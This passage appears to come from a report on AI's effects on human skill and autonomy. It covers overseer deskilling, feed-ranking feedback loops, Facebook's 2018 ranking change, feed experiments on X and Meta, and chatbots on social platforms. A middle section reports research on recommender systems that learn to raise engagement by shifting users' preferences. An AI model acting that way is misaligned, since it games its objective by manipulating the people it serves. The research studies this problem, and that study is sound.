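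A better study would randomly assign people to work with or without AI for a year or more. Researchers would test everyone without AI at the start and end, and again after several months of unassisted work. If the AI group fell behind and stayed behind, that would be strong evidence of lasting loss. If it caught up within weeks, the loss would matter mainly when people had to take over from the AI suddenly. The study would also compare the two groups' overall performance, including in cases where the AI fails. If the AI group did better and could handle those failures, losing some unaided skill would seem acceptable.

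### Keeping people able to take over

Regular work without AI is the most direct way to maintain practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. Neither tested the recommendation. But in the Polish study, doctors did 47% of the recorded examinations without AI after its introduction, and detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, frequent work without AI was not enough to prevent it.

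Working without AI can also harm the people affected by the decisions. If the software helps a doctor find more growths, a patient examined on a day without it may be worse off. The lender could avoid this by having officers practise on old applications. Simulations can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems as well as responses to particular faults.

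An overseer can also stay in practice by judging some cases before she sees the AI's output, provided that she learns when she was wrong. The lender could ask an officer to judge 20 applications a week this way, then show her a second officer's careful assessment. Single-session experiments can't show whether this preserves skill over years.

Rotation moves staff between work with and without AI. A loan officer might spend one week in six assessing a type of loan that the model doesn't handle. By Bainbridge's argument about practice, this should help if the manual work resembles the work she would have to take over from the model. If the model handles mortgages, assessing business loans may do little to keep up her skill with them.

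Testing people's skill without AI can show whether these measures work. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. However, it takes a long time to detect a change in one doctor's skill from routine examinations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a doctor's detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 820 examinations from before the fall and as many from after it. Most of the Norwegian doctors did between 70 and 330 per phase. A hospital could instead test each doctor on recorded examinations with known answers, though this would not test how well the doctor handles the camera.

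Practice and tests do little for an officer who has the skill but no practical authority. The lender could compare her final decisions with the views she recorded before seeing the model's recommendations. If she first disagrees with the model in 30 of 500 cases but follows its recommendation in all 30, the lender should find out why. She may have decided that the model was right, or she may have learned that disagreeing with it gets her into trouble. If she is avoiding trouble, her manager has to change how he treats overrides.

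## How feed ranking changes what users do

Feed ranking, the automated choice and ordering of the posts each user sees, can change people's behaviour without anyone intending it. What a user does on a social platform affects what it shows her next, but she may not think she is deciding anything as she scrolls, unlike a loan officer who knows she is using a model to help make decisions.

### One cycle of a ranking system

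When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts, perhaps 500 from her friends, groups and the pages she follows. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely she is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

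The ranking system then displays the posts in order of score. The user likes some, comments on others and scrolls past the rest. The system records these actions, which platforms call engagement, and engineers retrain the model on the records. The records contain little information about the posts near the bottom of the list, because the user never reached them.

Real formulas are more complicated. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, reports that Facebook ranked posts on more than 10,000 variables. The weights still matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Post A is a holiday photo, and post B is a question about whether the town should ban cars from its centre.

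| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 1 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 4% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.29 |

If a like still counts for 1 but a comment now counts for more than 1.5, post B ranks above post A, even though neither the posts nor the user has changed.

Authors then change what they post. Suppose a local newspaper publishes five posts like A and five like B each week. After the new weights take effect, its B posts reach 1,000 people each and its A posts only 400. An editor who wants readers will soon publish more posts like B, even if she knows nothing about the formula. If the company later restores the old weights, the old feed may not return at once, because authors will be writing fewer posts like A.

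New ranking weights can change what users do in three ways. Users may see different posts and respond to those, authors may produce different posts, or users' preferences may shift, meaning that using the system changes what they want or believe. After a preference shift, users would argue more even if the platform showed them the old feed again. The company's records would show more comments in all three cases.

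### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed at the time, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those higher in the feed. Users would see less from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on Facebook.

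According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the company also acted because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights, reports Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and used earlier experiments to estimate whether extra likes or comments led people to post more. They settled on these values for the first half of 2018:

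| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 (Hagey and Horwitz give 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a "significant" RSVP) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook could multiply the points by 0.5 if the two people only shared a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A comment generally counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text, so a five-word insult could earn as many points as a five-word message of sympathy. If every comment in the invented example were significant, post A would score 0.40 and post B 1.54.

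The change slowed the decline in comments, and users came to find content from close contacts more trustworthy and meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook fell as predicted, but Metz, citing a 2019 internal note, reports that people spent more time looking at their feeds.

Staff also saw signs that the new ranking was causing problems. In surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. That autumn, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained that its most divisive posts spread widely while its articles about animals and self-care struggled. One post about race drew 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. A Polish political party told Facebook that the new ranking had led its social media team to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents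 got the most engagement.

These accounts are fairly good evidence that authors adapted, since the parties were admitting to something unflattering. But the 80% is one team's estimate, and publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices. BuzzFeed's traffic had also just fallen by 13%. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which could explain the rise without any change in ranking.

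Facebook altered the formula several times. In 2019, it considered reducing the weight of reaction emojis but dropped the proposal at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. In spring 2020, it stopped giving posts about health and civic matters a boost for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. A team leader wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely, but would not launch it if it materially reduced Facebook's measure of meaningful social interactions.

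After lowering the weight of the "angry" reaction to 1.5, Facebook cut it to zero later in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity was unaffected, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that some press coverage implied Facebook had singled out anger, when the original five-point weight applied to all the new reactions, including "love" and "haha".

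Facebook disputed much of the criticism. A spokesman told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. The staff had not claimed that it was, and a ranking change can make political posts nastier without starting political conflict. A spokeswoman told CNN that the change was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already ranked posts by likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had tested several versions first. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then a vice president of the company, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" in its wider series on Facebook.

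### The loop in a controlled experiment

Leaked documents can't separate the effect of a ranking change from everything else that happened in 2018. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site to test the feedback between clicks and ranking. American participants reported their political views on a topic and saw ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. They clicked on one and could then say whether they would like or share it. Each click moved the article up the ranking for later participants.

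The researchers compared two versions of the site, with 1,534 participants in total. In the neutral version, only clicks counted and everyone saw the same ranking. In the other, an article that someone liked or shared gained 101 points instead of one, and the left, centre and right each had a separate ranking. In this version, people on the left and right clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, and 15% to 20% less often on centrist ones. People in the centre showed no significant change.

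An earlier round with 432 people helps explain the result. Participants with extreme views liked or shared roughly half of the articles they clicked on, while others did so with 30% to 40%. The articles that extreme participants favoured therefore rose in the ranking, and less extreme people on the same side saw them near the top. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to get a click, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to get one as the tenth, other things being equal.

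The experiment supports the idea that ranking can change what people read without first changing what they believe. However, it measured only clicks, not opinions, and participants had to choose a political article, whereas in real life they might have scrolled on to something non-political. It also changed the reward for engagement and the personalisation together, although in D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations each increased extreme and polarised reading by itself. Only 12 separate rankings developed under each version, so a few chance early clicks could have influenced the results more than the number of participants suggests.

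### Engagement and what users want

A user who keeps scrolling may not want more of the same. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. He may refill it, thinking she loves crisps, when she hoped he would take it away. If she had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be kind.

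Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as her real ones. With probability p, a post appeals to her impulsive self, and she moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Otherwise her reflective self decides. After each post, her reflective interest continues with probability q. While it lasts, a post is worth v to her on average, and each post takes time that she could have spent on something worth W. Once her interest has ended, every further post simply costs her W. If she visits at all, her average session is:

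posts seen = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts she has a considered interest in, and the second covers those she sees because she hasn't managed to stop. If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away. With W = 1 and v = 1.5, the formulas give:

| Content | Posts per session | Net benefit to the user |
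|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Some pull (q = 0.9, p = 0.5) | 11 | 4 |
| Strong pull (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| The most she will tolerate (q = 0.9, p = 0.83) | 15 | 0 |
| Even stronger pull (q = 0.9, p = 0.9) | 0, because she quits | 0 |
| No pull, but more lasting interest (q = 0.933, p = 0) | 15 | 7.5 |

If a company gradually increased the pull of its feed, a user's sessions would lengthen until she suddenly quit. Just before quitting, she would see 15 posts in a session and gain nothing. If the company instead made its content more interesting, she would also see 15 posts, but would gain 7.5. The company can't distinguish these cases by session length alone. The company in the model confuses them even though it has no profit motive and wants only to make its users happy.

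The model shows that engagement can mislead, but not how often. It also assumes that the user correctly predicts how hard it will be to stop. Someone who underestimates this could keep coming back even though it leaves them worse off. The reflective self may also sometimes be wrong, since people can enjoy a silly video and afterwards feel they shouldn't have.

Some users describe a conflict between the news they want and the posts they engage with. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to build a feed for an invented person, the participants chose better sources and considered the result more satisfying than a feed that maximised engagement. The researchers excluded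 people without this gap, so the interviews can't show how common it is.

### Systems that gain by changing their users

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's preferences stay the same, but a ranking system might also raise its score by changing them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a system that engineers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. It might drive away the unpredictable users or change what the rest like to click on. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for any change in a system's inputs that the system causes. Such a shift can be harmless or even the purpose of the system, as when a collision warning leads a driver to brake.

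A system that could gain in this way won't necessarily do so. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which one action lost half a point immediately but gained a full point on the next turn. Basic learning programs rewarded only for the current turn avoided the action, as intended. The researchers then trained many such programs side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Large groups often learned to take the action, though the reward had not changed. A company that runs several versions of its ranking for weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement is selecting in a similar way, though the researchers did not study such tests.

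They also simulated a news site. With the same selection process, its recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had designed the simulation so that seeing an article at the top of the list always made users more interested in its topic.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured what simulated users might lose. One recommender aimed for immediate engagement, and the other for engagement over a whole series of choices. The researchers then valued the chosen items according to different sets of preferences:

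| Preferences used to value the items | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those users would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender pushed users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Users were better off judged by their new preferences, but got nothing of value judged by their original ones. The recommender that aimed for immediate engagement also moved users' preferences, though less.

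Neither simulation involved real users. The 2022 researchers chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would benefit from shifting preferences, and noted that nobody had measured how much such harmful influence happens in practice. The simulations show that a system can learn to shift preferences if people respond to content as assumed, but not that any platform's ranking does so. Experiments on real platforms are a better test of how users respond.

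### When influence becomes manipulation

People's preferences often change for good reasons, so a preference shift is not necessarily harmful. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty of judging such shifts with the example of Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. Ten exposures total +800, so if leaving him alone scores zero, a system that maximises the total will convert him. Judged by his original preferences, the same ten exposures total −1,000. Recommenders that learn to maximise engagement over time in effect use the first calculation, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

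Using a person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem, because if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would act to keep him one. The paper compares eight rules and finds that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. No one can identify the objectionable cases from the numbers alone, because the same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lessons and later loves to play.

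Judging influence requires looking at how it works. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Persuasion, by contrast, openly gives her reasons to weigh, and coercion openly removes her acceptable alternatives. A manipulated person believes she is deciding for herself, and she can't resist an influence she doesn't notice.

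On this account, a company would manipulate a user if it worked out that she scrolls longest when she is lonely and secretly used this to keep her online. Facebook's 2018 change is a less clear case, because users couldn't see the weights, but the company had announced the change and nothing in the documents suggests that it set out to spread anger. A learning system that gradually comes to shift users' preferences has no intention in the ordinary sense, although the effect on the user may be the same. The case for calling this manipulation is stronger if a company discovers the effect and knowingly relies on it.

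One objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that manipulation can happen in full view. Suppose an app tells a user that her friend will lose a 200-day streak of shared messages if she leaves now. She can see that the message is designed to make her feel guilty, and she stays anyway. Defenders of the definition could call this pressure instead of manipulation, but the label makes little difference to her autonomy. If a company only had to avoid secrecy, it could publish its ranking formula without changing how strongly its feed encourages impulsive use.

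People can also lose autonomy without anyone manipulating them. The user who sees five more posts than she wanted still has her own values but fails to act on them, whereas Bob acts on values he holds because of the system. Under Christman's test, Bob would reflect critically on those values and on how he came to hold them. If the system had changed him thoroughly enough, he might pass, even though the change would have horrified him beforehand.

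## What experiments on social platforms have found

Researchers typically test feed ranking on real platforms by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and comparing those users with others who keep the usual feed. Most of the large experiments so far have been about American politics.

### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

In 2014, researchers published an experiment in which Facebook had changed how much positive and negative content some users saw. The idea behind it, as Ferrara and Yang (2015) describe in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, is that people may pick up the emotions over-represented in their feeds, even without in-person cues. According to *Digital emotional regulation paradox*, a later study of social media and resilience, the change measurably affected what users later posted. Posts are imperfect evidence of mood, though, because someone may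 hold back a cheerful post when her friends seem miserable.

The experiment also caused a dispute over consent. Facebook had not asked users whether they wanted to take part, and the researchers treated acceptance of the company's data policy as consent. Critics objected that accepting a general policy when opening an account does not amount to agreeing to an experiment on one's emotions. In the later trials, researchers recruited volunteers instead, which avoids the objection, but volunteers may differ from users who would not volunteer.

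### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics worked with Meta to test changes to the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. In one trial, with more than 20,000 people on each platform, some users got a chronological feed for three months instead of the ranked one. In another, Facebook removed reshared posts from some users' feeds. Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to UT Austin, the university of one of the lead researchers.

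UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms in 2020 election* (2023) reports that the chronological feed contained less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences, but also more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. People used the platforms less with the chronological feed. The researchers had hypothesised that it would reduce polarisation over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, but they detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes. Removing reshares cut the amount of political news in people's feeds, also without a detectable effect on their opinions.

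During the trial, however, Facebook changed its ranking by introducing temporary emergency measures after the election against false claims of voter fraud. In a 2024 letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues showed that these measures reduced the misinformation seen by the comparison group, which still had the ranked feed. The trial had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which readers could have mistaken for a finding about Facebook's everyday ranking.

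The trial's authors published a reply. Courthouse News reports that Meta told the editor of *Science*, which had published the trial, that the company had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

The criticism affects the findings on misinformation more than those on attitudes. For attitudes, it means the trial partly compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranking. The trial might have found a difference if it had used the everyday ranking, but nobody has shown this.

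Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who disclosed the company's internal documents, also objected that thousands of users had already joined huge groups by autumn 2020, and that posts from these groups would flood a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023). If so, switching off the algorithm would not remove people from the groups it had already led them to join.

### Switching it on at X

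Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited 4,965 active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks that summer. Some people therefore switched to the ranked feed, some switched to the chronological feed, and the rest kept the feed they had.

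Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on differed afterwards from those who did not:

| Outcome | Kept the chronological feed | Switched the algorithm on |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Were unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
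| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. That would move the middle person in a line of 100 users, ordered from least to most conservative, about five places. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

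The algorithm did not detectably change which party people identified with, their well-being, or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other party's).

Switching the algorithm off did not move views back. Among the 3,759 people who started with the ranked feed, the index barely differed between those who kept it and those who left it. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, so a liberal shift of 0.12 is very unlikely.

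Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect lasts because of the accounts people follow. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed, and far fewer from news organisations (11% instead of 27%). People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. A follow lasts until the user cancels it, so these activists' posts also appear in the user's chronological feed. In a small subsample, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5).

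This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers randomised which feed people saw but not which accounts they followed, so the follows may not have caused the change in views. Nobody in the trial switched the algorithm on and then off again, which would have tested persistence directly. Instead, the comparison is between two groups, one of which had chosen the chronological feed and may have wanted more control. The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, but they could not adjust for personality.

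The trial can't show whether X's managers intended the conservative shift. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that it may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. Posts in the ranked feed had far more likes, reposts and comments. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform.

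### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; an early version of a paper published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that changed only one kind of content. Volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as the page loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and posts with at least four counted as hostile.

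In summer 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the trial. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants saw about 91% fewer hostile posts than their comparison group for seven days, and others saw about 23% more. The researchers measured participants' feelings towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other side (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Someone who would otherwise have rated their opponents at 30 would rate them at about 32 after seeing fewer hostile posts, or 27 to 28 after seeing more. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. That comparison makes the effects sound lasting, but the trial did not test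 whether they last, because the final survey took place the day after the week of altered feeds.

Emotions changed too, but perhaps only briefly. In surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. People who saw more hostile posts reported similar increases. In the survey after the trial, the researchers found no significant difference in either emotion.

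Piccardi and colleagues detected no effect on engagement, but they could have missed a sizeable one. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, while the comparison group reshared 0.52%, and even this twofold difference was not statistically significant.

### Five rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same method for longer and on more platforms. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. They analysed data from 9,386 American users, 2,729 of whom kept the platforms' own rankings. The others each got one of five alternatives. Two promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The third showed posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, the fourth showed political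 posts that a language model predicted both sides would value, and the fifth added news from credible sources.

Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move the person in the middle of the line of 100 people only about one place. The gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier trial, but that figure covered only feelings towards the other side. Part of the 1.5 degrees came from people cooling towards their own side, so warmth towards the other side rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

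The changes in time spent were also small. Each day, people spent about 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Even 22 seconds might matter to a company with billions of users. The claim in the paper's subtitle, less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", holds for X but not quite for the other two. The increase on X suggests that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximise the time people spend on it.

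People rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Ratings fell most under the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, perhaps because the added content was unpleasant or displaced posts that people valued. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Even the ranking designed to increase knowledge of the news had no detectable effect on it, though it was one of the two that significantly reduced polarisation by themselves. The other was the ranking that also demoted insults and outrage.

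The fall in polarisation needs confirmation. It was significant only at the usual 5% level, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If the ten outcomes were independent and none had changed, the chance that at least one would reach that level is about 40%. All five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The final survey also received only 3,739 responses, though the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between rankings.

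### Engagement compared with what users say they want

These trials measured changes in users, but not whether users got the posts they wanted. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users rated each tweet and said whether they wanted to see others like it, without knowing which feed it came from.

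Tweets in Twitter's ranked feed expressed more anger than the newest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Users said they felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets. Overall, they liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). Earlier tests at Twitter had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

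*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* finds that X amplifies content at odds with many users' values, especially those of Democrats. The paper suggests that Democrats argue with posts they object to, and that the ranking algorithm counts their replies as interest and shows them more of the same. It did not test this explanation causally.

Ranking posts by what people say they want could have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's tweets this way, hostility fell, but mainly because attacks on the user's own side disappeared. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The study had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with more posts available might find more civil ones from political opponents.

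Young participants in a study by Kim and colleagues built feeds for an invented person. These feeds were less one-sided, with about as even a political mix as a feed ranked by engagement. But the researchers had chosen a balanced set of 15 posts, and people may want varied news for someone else while still preferring their own side when they read for themselves.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
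|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Ranked feed to chronological | Three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | Seven days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other side |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Up to six months | Gap between the sides 1.5 degrees smaller |

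The trials changed different things. Meta's chronological feed reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have offset each other. The browser extension in Piccardi and colleagues' trial targeted posts likely to make people dislike the other side, so it is unsurprising that the extension affected that dislike when a general switch to a chronological feed did not.

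The results also conflict less than they seem to. The published figures for switching on X's algorithm imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations for the effect on an index that includes affective polarisation. The five new rankings produced a fall of 0.027 standard deviations, which is within that interval. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 21,500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Measuring the same people before and after reduces the number needed, but a trial can still easily miss the effect.

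Opinions on current events are probably easier to change than party loyalties. Many people have supported the same party for decades, but in summer 2023 they were still forming views on the investigations into Trump. That could explain why X's algorithm changed only the former. It doesn't explain the Meta result, since those researchers also looked for changes in political opinions. The platform, the year and the direction of the switch could all have contributed to the difference between the two results.

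Trials also differ in how much of a person's feed they control. Browser extensions work only on computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones, so an extension that re-ranks posts leaves most of what they see unchanged. Piccardi and colleagues asked people to use X only through the website, which may be one reason they found a larger effect than Stray and colleagues did.

A week-long experiment may be too short to show effects that appear only after people follow new accounts and change their habits, but it may also measure immediate reactions that later fade. Stray and colleagues believe their trial was long enough for users to adjust to the new rankings. However, participants joined at different times, and three of the five rankings started late.

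The participants also differed from typical users. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. In the six-month trial, 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Gauthier and colleagues recruited people who used X at least several times a month, and expect smaller effects on occasional users.

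A trial that changes only individual users' feeds cannot measure how a ranking affects authors. If a platform-wide change led a newspaper to write angrier posts, its readers would see those posts whichever ranking they had, so comparing two groups of readers would not reveal the effect. In a trial with a few thousand volunteers, the newspaper would not notice that some of its readers had a different ranking. To measure this effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities or countries and compare them with others.

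Stray and colleagues expect the benefits of their rankings to grow, because politicians and journalists would write more constructive posts to reach more readers. That is possible, but authors might also learn to use words that the software ranks highly without becoming more constructive. Facebook's 2018 change also affected authors in ways the company did not intend.

### Behaviour, attitudes and autonomy

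The evidence is strongest for ranking's effects on behaviour. Ranking changes what people see, which accounts they follow and, to a lesser extent, how long they stay on the platform. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' controlled experiment, it also changed which articles people clicked on.

The evidence on attitudes supports only the claim that some rankings, on some platforms, shift some political views or feelings by a small amount. It does not show that ranking algorithms caused America's political divisions. The Meta trials do not rule out a political effect of ranking, because they measured what happens when people who have used an algorithm for years stop using it. Small average shifts could still matter on a platform with tens of millions of users, though none of these results shows that a new ranking changed how people voted.

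None of the trials measured autonomy directly. Survey answers, like clicks, look the same whether arguments persuaded a user or repetition wore her down. Costa writes in *Does X’s Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* that users changed their views "without necessarily realizing why", but the trial did not test whether they realised why.

The strongest evidence of a threat to autonomy is that Twitter's ranking selected political tweets that users said they wanted less than the newest political tweets. Such a feed makes it harder for people to act on their own aims, even if their opinions never change. But users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so they would not necessarily be better off with a chronological feed.

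Well-meant rankings can also influence people without their noticing. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, 74% of participants said they noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, though it changed how some of them felt about their political opponents. These participants had agreed to take part in an experiment. If a platform introduced the same ranking for everyone without telling them, it might reduce hostility, but users would have no more say over the influence than they have now.

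## Chatbots inside social platforms

A chatbot writes a new reply for each user and can respond to what she says next, whereas feed ranking chooses among existing posts. Some chatbots on social platforms answer in public. On X, a user can tag the chatbot Grok in a thread to ask whether a post is true, and everyone who reads the thread sees the answer. Others are private assistants, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp and Instagram. Companion characters also talk in private, but each has a name and a personality and chats like a friend or partner. In 2024, Meta introduced a tool that let Instagram users create them. Businesses can also use a Meta chatbot to deal with customers in WhatsApp, Instagram messages and Messenger (Hale, 2026, *Meta's AI Business Agent is a small and medium businesses guru*).

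Some accounts don't disclose that an AI writes their posts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. It also cites reports that covert influence operations use AI to talk with the public.

Usage figures are incomplete. *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's apps had 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, but that includes people who never talk to Meta AI. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October that people use Meta AI most in WhatsApp, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's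 new AI agent, Muse, in a month and a half, though some may have tried it only once.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of how people use chatbots, on social platforms and elsewhere. In one, nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". In another, nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice.

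### Persuasion

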